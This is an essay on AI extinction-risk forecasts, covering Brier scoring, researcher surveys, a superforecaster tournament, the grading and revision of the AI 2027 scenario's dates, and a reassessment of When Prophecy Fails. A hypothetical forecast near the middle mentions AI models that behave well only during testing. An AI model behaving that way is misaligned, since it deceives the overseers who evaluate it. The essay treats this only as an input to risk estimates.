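In August 2025 Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer, argued to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter working on a book about the community, that probabilities restrict what people can claim. Metz had said on a podcast that because nobody knows the future, "we can make any claim we want". But the more confident you are that bond prices will rise, the less confident you can be that they will fall, and over time anyone can check whose probabilities were more accurate. The same rules apply to doom, so it is inconsistent to think that extinction is more likely by 2030 than by 2050.

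Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes your expected score worse, because if you believe the probability is *q* but announce *p*, that score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

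Each year that humanity survives is evidence about forecasts of doom, even though nobody would be left to calculate Brier scores if everyone died. Suppose forecaster A gives a 10 per cent chance of doom within ten years, forecaster B gives 95 per cent, and each thinks the risk is the same every year. A then gives humanity a 0.9 chance of surviving all ten years, and so a chance of about 0.990 (the tenth root of 0.9) of surviving any one year. B's chance for one year is the tenth root of 0.05, or about 0.741. One safe year therefore favours A over B by 0.990 / 0.741, or about 1.34 to 1, and three safe years by about 2.4 to 1. Someone who began by thinking A and B equally likely to be right would, after those three years, give A a 70 per cent chance of being right. After ten safe years the odds would be 18 to 1 in A's favour.

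Survival counts heavily against B because B put the chance of disaster at 26 per cent a year. It is much weaker evidence in milder disagreements. If one person had put the chance of disaster within ten years at 1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, ten safe years would favour the first by only 0.99 / 0.9, or 1.1 to 1.

The sum for A and B also works only if B's claim is unconditional. If B meant that doom is 95 per cent likely once somebody builds superintelligence, then both of them expect the years before that to be safe, and we can learn almost nothing from those years about who is right. Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a conditional claim of this kind, so anyone who counts each safe year against it is mistaking it for an unconditional forecast. A figure that is conditional on superintelligence also shouldn't appear in a list next to Hubinger's as if the two were comparable.

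### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, whose respondents had all published at leading AI venues. Alexander reports that over half of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

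AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method using the 2023 round, which was very similar. The organisers wrote to everyone they could find contact details for who had published in six leading conferences and journals, around 20,000 people. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. They paid participants, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15 per cent.

With a response rate like that, some frightened researchers were probably keener to answer, but they don't account for the result. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very capable machines had the same median, 5 per cent, as everybody else. Few people quit when extinction came up, since about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end.

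The wording of the question matters more. The organisers randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median was 5 per cent for a version about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, and 10 per cent for a version that covered only such disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so at least one of these medians misstates what researchers would think if they considered both questions together. People also tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when few of them have changed their minds. This may partly explain the apparent rise between 2023 and 2024.

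The choice of average also matters. For the broader version in 2023, the mean was 16.2 per cent, over three times the median, because some researchers gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly reworded version of that question to the audience at a Harvard event before it started, and the mean was 50.5 per cent. The gap shows how much the result depends on who is asked, but it is weak evidence that Harvard audiences are gloomier than AI researchers, because this audience had chosen to attend and more than two years of AI progress had passed between the surveys.

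The same researchers were often also hopeful. In another question, they divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of AI. On average, they gave 23 per cent to "extremely good" and 9 per cent to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

Being good at machine learning doesn't make someone good at estimating the risk of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Answers about timelines are even less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that two descriptions of human-level AI, one of which was the full automation of labour, produced median dates more than 69 years apart. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full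 account of the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues warned of signs that their respondents were not accurate forecasters. The surveys are good evidence that fear of catastrophe is common among the people who build AI, but weak evidence about how likely catastrophe is.

### Superforecasters against specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether argument could bring such estimates closer together. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting political and economic events. The others were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or human extinction in general. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and finally in mixed teams. They could earn rewards for persuasive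 reasoning.

The median superforecaster put the probability of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The median AI specialist put it at 3 per cent, and the median general extinction specialist at 4.75 per cent, the highest of any group according to Shendruk. In nearly every group, individual answers ranged from zero to about 75 per cent. The superforecasters and the specialists hardly moved towards each other after months of discussion.

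There are reasons to distrust either side. People who find a danger alarming are more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that came due within months or a few years, where assuming little will change usually works well.

By 2025 the institute could check the forecasts on some of the tournament's nearer questions. Overall the two groups had been about equally accurate, but both had underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so that July. This counts against relying on the superforecasters' low figure for extinction just because they are superforecasters. It doesn't show that the specialists were right about extinction, since someone can underestimate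 what AI will be able to do and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

Since then the institute has set up a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that its median member expects AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century". A quarter of the panel put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040 at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. If AI does so, the Brier score will be 0.04 for a forecast of 81 per cent and 0.49 for one of 30 per cent. One question is far too few to rank anybody, but a panel that answers dozens will build up a record.

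The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, is also involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which uses AI systems as forecasters. Harford reports that these systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, starting from a billion pounds or a thousand lives. They give AI a chance of under 0.5 per cent of killing a tenth of the world's population by 2030, and under 5 per cent by 2050. Killing a tenth of humanity is a much easier condition to meet than killing everyone, so these forecasts conflict with Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that everyone will be killed by about 2036.

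Harford likes this approach because people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones. It works for dangers that grow out of ordinary accidents, but badly for the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which an AI causes no trouble until it is strong enough to win.

### Should people stop giving numbers?

Pinker's reported gibe about "moods with decimal points" fits anyone who announces 99.5 per cent, but not Alexander's openly rough estimate that the chance of extinction is between one in five and one in three. Pinker points out that even the low end is higher than the probability a betting market gives to Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but it also shows why numbers are useful. Readers can see at once what Alexander is claiming and reject it if they find it absurd.

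They can't do the same with "preposterous", which might mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. A one in a hundred chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million, which would justify a good deal of expense. At one in a billion, the expected loss is eight people. Pinker must have a rough probability in mind, or he couldn't say that the worry is out of proportion. Leaving out the number makes that judgement harder to question. Davis replied similarly to Metz, who doubted that trends in AI would continue. Davis thought this position was tenable, but said it was an uncertain judgement about probability like any other.

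Shendruk calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts draw on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of flights, but nobody has any data on extinction by AI. When an expert states a figure, people believe it because of the expert's reputation. She adds that averaging many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) makes a similar complaint about Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic. Gold argues that most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger will take it for an expert estimate, but no field has a record of predicting such events, and Hubinger left college in 2019. Gold wants people in Hubinger's position to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the probability.

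Their description of where the numbers come from is correct. Hubinger did write "I personally think", but a percentage can still sound like a measurement to someone unfamiliar with this use of probability. I would not conclude that words are safer. Christiano, who once said 50/50, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He gave no percentage, so readers couldn't tell whether he had become more or less worried, and they still had to take his word for it. Gold also makes a judgement about probability, without saying how large it is, when he writes that AI "of course" poses serious risks.

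Ben Recht's *The Doom Franchise* (2026) focuses more on politics. Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, thinks charts and simulations give predictions of doom an "illusory objectivity". Drawing on Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and government, he argues that once experts have turned a public question into a technical one, nobody else gets a say. He also cites Daniel Sarewitz, who holds that scientists with opposing values will never settle such a dispute, because every new result gives them more to argue about. Recht calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", since they describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build.

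If the companies are trying to build it, they are more likely to succeed, so a forecaster should take their plans into account. Recht ends by saying that the technologists' desires "are what should scare us". That fear also depends on a forecast of what would happen if they got their way. But he is right that a probability can't settle how much danger is acceptable, and AI researchers have no special authority on that. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, asked national security professionals separately how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and how much risk they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. A majority put the risk at or above what they would tolerate. Readers can dispute the estimate and the tolerance separately.

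Harford suspects that much of the "ritual exchange" of p(doom)s is meant to pass the time, get attention or build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not help. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered that people might want it in laptops and games consoles. Likewise, a government that knew the chance of doom was exactly 10 per cent still wouldn't know whether to inspect data centres or guard against engineered viruses.

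This is the best objection because it would hold even if the numbers were good. It counts against treating the figure as the main topic, though not against having one. One reply, from AI Impacts, is that policy decisions are already big bets on guesses about the future. A government that neither regulates AI nor studies how to regulate it has in effect guessed that the danger is small, but nobody can check that guess because the government never stated it.

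For some decisions the overall probability of doom hardly matters. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he didn't know how worried he ought to be. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, who asked him to join, argues that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they save over eight million lives in expectation. That number is the same whether the probability falls from 10 to 9.9 per cent or from 50 to 49.9, provided that 0.1 per cent means 0.1 percentage points. Cutting a 10 per cent risk by a thousandth of itself would save only about 800,000. Tsimerman still needs evidence that the work would reduce the risk by that much, and the size of the reduction is at least as hard to estimate as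 p(doom).

### What to state along with the number

A useful estimate would give a date and name the event, since human extinction is different from people surviving but no longer being in charge. If the estimate depends on a condition, it should also give the probability of that condition, so that readers can work out the overall figure. Giving a range also helps, as does saying what evidence would change the estimate.

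A hypothetical forecaster might say, "I think there is a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2036 some company will have built AI that beats the best people at nearly all intellectual work. If that happens, I think there is a 15 per cent chance that AI kills at least nine-tenths of humanity in the following ten years, though I could justify anything from 3 to 40 per cent. I would lower the 15 per cent to 5 if developers could reliably catch models that behave well only during testing." The overall figure is 0.6 × 0.15, or 9 per cent, close to Hubinger's. Critics could check the first forecast against events at the end of 2036 and dispute the 15 per cent immediately. They could also ask whether progress at catching such models should lower the estimate so much. The statement is too long for a headline, and anyone who repeats it will be tempted to shorten it to "9 per cent".

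## How have the dated forecasts held up, and what follows when they miss?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction. But most people who make one expect AI to pass certain milestones first, often by a stated date, and some of those dates have come. The most detailed set of dated milestones is in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Pinker mocked in his exchange with Alexander.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. The AI Futures Project, a small group run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario on 3 April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The group found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and included months and numbers so that people could later see who had been right.

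The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one Kokotajlo and colleagues thought most likely. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a forecaster can give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other single year, and still think the event will probably come after 2029. Their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at 50 per cent, were somewhat later than 2027. They added a note explaining this to the page in November 2025, after a great many people had seen the title.

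Readers also tend to run the group's milestones together:

- An *Automated Coder* can do all of an AI company's programming. The 2025 scenario had a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder".
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can do all the company's AI research, and is as good as the best human at choosing which experiments to run.
- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.
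- *Superintelligence* is much better than the best humans at those tasks.

All four milestones concern what AI can do, so whether a company reaches them on the predicted date or ten years late does not determine whether it loses control of the AI or whether anyone dies.

### Later, then sooner

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. With typical settings, the date moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. The group attributed most of the change to a better account of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less to events since April. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had distrusted the old model enough to set his own median at 2030 when it gave December 2028, and he was glad he had. Kokotajlo still felt that coding automation couldn't be more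 than five years off, but he mostly deferred to the new model.

If a change of method can move a date by three to five years, the original date was uncertain by at least that much. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises the same part of the scenario's timeline reasoning. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if half of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can at best go twice as fast. Kokotajlo's group assumed that a superhuman coder would make AI research 5 times faster and a superhuman researcher 25 times faster. To reach 25, the parts that AI can't speed up must take less than 4 per cent of the original time. The critique praises the work as "extremely forthright and thorough" but warns against taking its conclusions too seriously.

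In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions its AI 2027 scenario had made for 2025. For each quantitative prediction, it compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, those milestones would arrive 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group thought this range slightly too early because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

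The accuracy of the individual forecasts varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario put its leading company, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders thought the real leader was at most two months ahead.

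The forecasters graded their own predictions, but the grades don't look especially generous. A plain average of the 15 numerical predictions would have given 75 per cent. The forecasters averaged by category instead, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, and this produced the lower figure.

The graders also reported two figures for progress in the length of coding task that AI can complete. METR, an independent evaluator, measures this length by the time a person would need. Progress was running at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace on the graph the group had published, which contained an error. The 66 per cent figure seems the right one for judging what the group told the public, since readers saw the graph and not the model run.

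The graders judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace. Some of these were hard to get wrong, such as the prediction that AI companies would have a written specification for how their models behave, which the graders admitted was already true at publication. One reader complained that the graders had graded the size of the lead without saying which company they thought was leading.

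An outside tracker has also followed 53 predictions from the scenario, though it isn't wholly independent because it uses the AI Futures Project's own grades as a reference point. About a year after the scenario was published, the tracker listed 27 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, 4 as behind, and 22 as still emerging or not yet testable. The person running it noticed that abilities were mostly arriving later than predicted and dangers earlier. For example, an AI becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027 in the scenario, but about a year before that, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own.

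During 2026 the forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder came forward again.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| around the start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | new model, with less speed-up from partly automated research |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster progress on long coding tasks |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | added estimates based on programmers' speed-up and company revenue |

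Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained the April change mainly by new data from METR. Kokotajlo now thought that the length of task AI could manage was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half. He also reduced the length of task an Automated Coder had to complete, from three years of a person's work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time and a simple exponential trend, that reduction brings the date forward by about 1.6 doublings, or six months, which is perhaps a third of his 18-month revision.

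By August the group had a simpler method that doesn't depend on task lengths. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, take the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers and assume that its excess over one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

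The forecast date depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which nobody knows well. A METR study had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives spring 2029 and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027. The group graded the scenario again in August and this time found events moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace.

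### Back to 2027

On 10 November 2026 the group announced that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their individual estimates of the chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent. Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

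Their biggest reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's progress had about doubled in speed, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was therefore multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Even the most aggressive version of their model, from August, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November.

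A result that surprising is a good reason to revise the model and also to check the measurement. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3. At 1.3, AI's share would be a factor of only about 1.2, which would hardly have been surprising. The group supported its forecast by extrapolating several other trends, which mostly pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But two of these relied on Anthropic's own figures for how much its staff use AI, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

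It may be hard to agree on whether the forecast came true. Lifland and colleagues define a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. No company will face that choice, so somebody will have to guess what it would do. The forecast also applies only if there is no substantial slowdown, but the same post calls for a pause across the industry, and many people inside the companies want one too. If a pause happens and the milestone doesn't arrive, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. The group could reduce this problem by saying now which measures would count as a substantial slowdown.

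An accurate date would also be little help in predicting what happens afterwards. The scenario's deadly and hopeful endings start from much the same predictions about AI's abilities, so even if all those predictions came true, nobody could tell from them which ending to expect.

### Other people's dates

Yudkowsky's early dated forecasts did badly. Garfinkel's list includes the failed prediction about nanotechnology by 2010 and a 2001 forecast that Yudkowsky's small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky's more recent claims are harder to check. He told the Guardian in 2024 that humanity might have two years left, or ten. That range runs to 2034, so human survival to the end of 2026 counts only slightly against him. His book gives no date for extinction. This fits its argument, which is about the outcome rather than the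 path, but readers can't tell from it whether his judgement of timing has improved.

Kokotajlo's earlier record is better. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario of the years up to 2026. His group says he got many things wrong but foresaw AI that reasons step by step before answering, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. This partly explains why people took *AI 2027* seriously.

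Other forecasters have erred in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project's review of older work, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then changed this to 2040 in 1999. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted it for the late 2020s, which has held up far better than most people would have guessed then. More cautious researchers have since had to make their dates earlier. A detailed model by the researcher Tom Davidson originally gave 2040, but with up-to-date figures for computing power and software gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

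Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that it was "strikingly plausible" for AI to be doing the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Two years later, an outside scorecard of eight of his main claims listed three as on track: that AI would outdo college graduates at office work by 2025 or 2026, that the computing power and efficiency behind it would keep growing at the same rate, and that investment would rise sharply. It listed four as unresolved, including the claim about 2027.

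The scorecard marked one of Aschenbrenner's claims as wrong. He expected freely downloadable models to fall behind while American companies kept their methods secret, but Chinese ones were only three to six months behind in mid-2026. A commenter thought this too harsh, because the best models were still private. The grader replied that Aschenbrenner's policy advice had depended on the stronger claim, and that each prediction should be judged by what a careful reader would have understood in 2024. That rule is sensible for all predictions, including those that would look better under a charitable reading. The grader had an interest in promoting the scorecard and used an AI model, Claude, for much of the research.

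Pinker has attached few dates to his doubts about AI, so there is little to score. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) describes emails about whether larger successors to GPT-3 could eventually do all human intellectual work. Aaronson wrote that GPT-3's blunders struck Pinker, Marcus and two other sceptics more than its abilities did, while he and Alexander had the opposite reaction. The abilities turned out to be the better guide to what came next. Pinker's judgement looks poor in hindsight, but it didn't specify what GPT-3's successors would fail to do, or by when, so it can't be scored against him in the way that the SWE-bench forecast was scored against Kokotajlo's group.

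Some sceptics have also made dated predictions that could prove wrong. *My AI Predictions for 2027* says that "none of the sci-fi Hollywood stuff" in the scenario will come true. It predicts that by the end of that year, Chinese spies won't have stolen a leading model, the president won't have seriously discussed nationalising AI, no government committee with real power will have debated a pause, and humans won't be on the verge of losing control. Predicting that none of these dramatic events will happen is riskier than it can look. The full list has at least six, and if each had an independent 15 per cent chance of happening, the chance of none happening would be only 38 per cent.

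In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the sceptic looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027. One reply, apparently from the scenario's own team, said the team also expected timelines to be longer than 2027. Since November 2026 the two sides have had a real disagreement again.

### Does failure strengthen belief?

Many people expect doomsday groups to become more convinced when the predicted day passes without disaster. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread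 so much light that God had called off the flood.

According to the book, the members had shown little interest in converts before that night, but afterwards they eagerly contacted newspapers to spread the news. Festinger and his colleagues argued that people who have given up a great deal for a belief, and have others around them who share it, find it easier to win converts than to admit a mistake. The case helped popularize Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which is about the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done, and what they do to relieve it.

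Kelly (2025) used newly opened archives in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its writers knew it. He found that Martin's group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, her most important follower, had sent out prophecies that a magazine printed in September and October 1954, and members tried hard to persuade some teenage boys who visited the house.

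Kelly shows that the book described similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December a man came to sell Martin cemetery plots, and she spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book counts this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, after the aliens had missed an appointment, she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book cites this as an example of the group's energetic efforts to convert people.

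The researchers also influenced what they were studying. One observer pretended to receive messages from aliens. Martin believed that another, Riecken, was spiritually important and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to appear, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed and gave him a passionate speech about keeping faith. Riecken then came back and announced that his doubts had gone, and Martin brightened and began writing the message about the cancelled flood. So the book's best evidence of believers rescuing their own faith came after Riecken, a psychologist, had tried to revive it.

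The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly calls this recanting. But Laughead suggested to the same magazine that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted, which sounds a lot like explaining away the failure. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads went deeper into UFO belief afterwards. He also thought that flaws in one study weakened the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly seemed to believe.

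Both points are reasonable, but they leave little support for the claim that failure makes people recruit harder. Kelly cites later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses. None found this effect, and in some of them recruitment or enthusiasm fell. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), Kelly argues that scholars overestimate how often such groups survive, because groups that collapse are harder to find and study. In the published cases, the most common result was the end of the group. Groups did better if their prophecy rested on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if it rested on one person's revelations.

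*Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong post about Kelly's findings, notes that Yudkowsky used the book as a source for his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". He suggested that doubters leave first after a failure, so those who remain are more convinced on average. If five members are 90 per cent sure and five are 50 per cent sure, the average is 70 per cent. When the doubters leave, it rises to 90, although nobody has become surer. This arithmetic holds even if the book's account of Martin is false. A rise in average certainty between surveys of a forum from different years may therefore reflect who left, not a change in anyone's views.

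So far Kokotajlo's group hasn't behaved like the believers in Festinger's book. When early results fell short, it published a figure of 65 per cent and kept its later dates. It then moved the dates forward in response to evidence it named. But missing a benchmark score is a mild disappointment. The harder test will come if 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher even though nobody has slowed down.

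### A date for changing one's mind

In mid-2025 a longtime LessWrong user proposed planning for a disappointment of that kind. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that if things feel "basically like" they did in 2025 when January 2028 arrives, the community should stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. The writer compares warnings about AI to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. The post is meant as a "stop loss order", which an investor places in advance to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. Deciding in advance helps because people who wait until the day can usually find a reason to hold on.

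If disaster doesn't come, people can argue that their warnings prevented it and carry on as before. Under the proposal, the community would therefore also work out beforehand how a world where the warnings had worked would differ from one where they had been exaggerated.

Committing in advance is a good idea, but an investor's order specifies a price, whereas the writer admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today". Critics in the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028* objected more strongly to the date. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines expected the decisive period to be around 2032 to 2037, so an ordinary 2028 would be no evidence against perhaps 80 per cent of the forecasts people had registered. The writer, who had heard almost entirely from people worried about the next few years, replied, "I honestly didn't know that." By the end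 of the discussion, at least one critic believed the writer had dropped the plan.

The person who misunderstood had been in the community since 2011, yet had come away with a much shorter timeline than the typical one. Commenters suggested that short timelines deserve more attention because, if they are right, there is little time left to act, and also that frightening, imminent forecasts spread better. Both can be true, and one commenter argued that people should correct for how easily such forecasts spread before deciding how much extra weight to give short timelines. Another predicted that many people would remember the short dates as confident promises and hold it against the whole field when they passed.

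Some commenters preferred other conditions. One expected growth in computing power to slow sharply by around 2030 and suggested a review in 2032 or 2034. Another thought each person should use their own forecast, so that those who expected the end in 2027 would relax in 2028 and everyone else would keep working. This seems the fairest version because it tests people on what they said, but it only works for people who stated a forecast.

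### How much should a forecast move?

A forecaster who keeps changing dates might be learning, or might just be following the news. One way to tell the difference without knowing the right answer starts from the rule that today's probability should equal the expected value of tomorrow's. If you think next month's test results are equally likely to leave you at 80 per cent or at 40 per cent, you should be at 60 per cent now. If you expect to be more worried next month, you should be more worried today.

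Augenblick and Rabin turned this rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50 per cent and zero when someone is sure either way. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

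The proof assumes that today's probability, *p*, equals the average of tomorrow's, *p*′. The average of (*p*′ − *p*)² is then the average of *p*′² minus *p*². Under the same assumption, the expected fall in uncertainty, which is *p*(1 − *p*) minus the average of *p*′(1 − *p*′), simplifies to the same expression.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate it with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25 per cent, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. Half the time the first coin lands tails and the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50 per cent and then goes to either zero or 100 per cent, a total movement of 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

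A forecaster's probability that an Automated Coder will exist by the end of 2027 might go from 0.5 to 0.3, then to 0.6 and then to 0.8. The movement is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.17, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. The forecaster has moved nearly twice as much as the gain in certainty would justify. Over many questions, a pattern like this would suggest overreacting to news, while too little movement would suggest underreacting, such as by ignoring evidence that doesn't fit.

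One sequence of forecasts is weak evidence of irrationality, though, because rational people sometimes receive conflicting news. Augenblick and Rabin show that for someone who starts at 50 per cent, total movement has to exceed 2.69 before one sequence can reject rationality at the usual 5 per cent level. A forecaster swinging between 30 and 70 per cent would need about 17 swings to get there. A single sequence with hardly any movement can't prove irrationality. Among more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 political events, they found about 20 per cent more movement than rational updating would produce. So some overreaction is normal even among people who forecast regularly.

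The test applies to probabilities, but the AI Futures Project's updates mostly report median dates, and a rational person can expect their median to move. Suppose you give a 60 per cent chance that AI will automate coding in 2028 and a 40 per cent chance that it will do so in 2040. Your median is 2028. When you find out which is true, your median will either stay at 2028 or jump to 2040, so on average it will move almost five years later. Real forecasts are often lopsided in this way. In August 2026 Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10 per cent chance that it would come after October 2070.

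A date that keeps receding can also be rational. If someone believes there is a steady 10 per cent chance each year, their median date is always about six and a half years away. Each uneventful year moves it a year later, as in the LessWrong writer's Shepard tone. But they should become less sure of the 10 per cent as the quiet years add up.

To make its revisions testable, Kokotajlo's group would need to pick events with fixed deadlines and publish a probability for each at every update. Its November figure of 35 to 65 per cent for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 is a start, especially if each forecaster's number stays on record. That forecast can be checked on 1 January 2028, the same month the LessWrong post chose for a rethink.

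## How are insiders, experts and defectors used as authorities?

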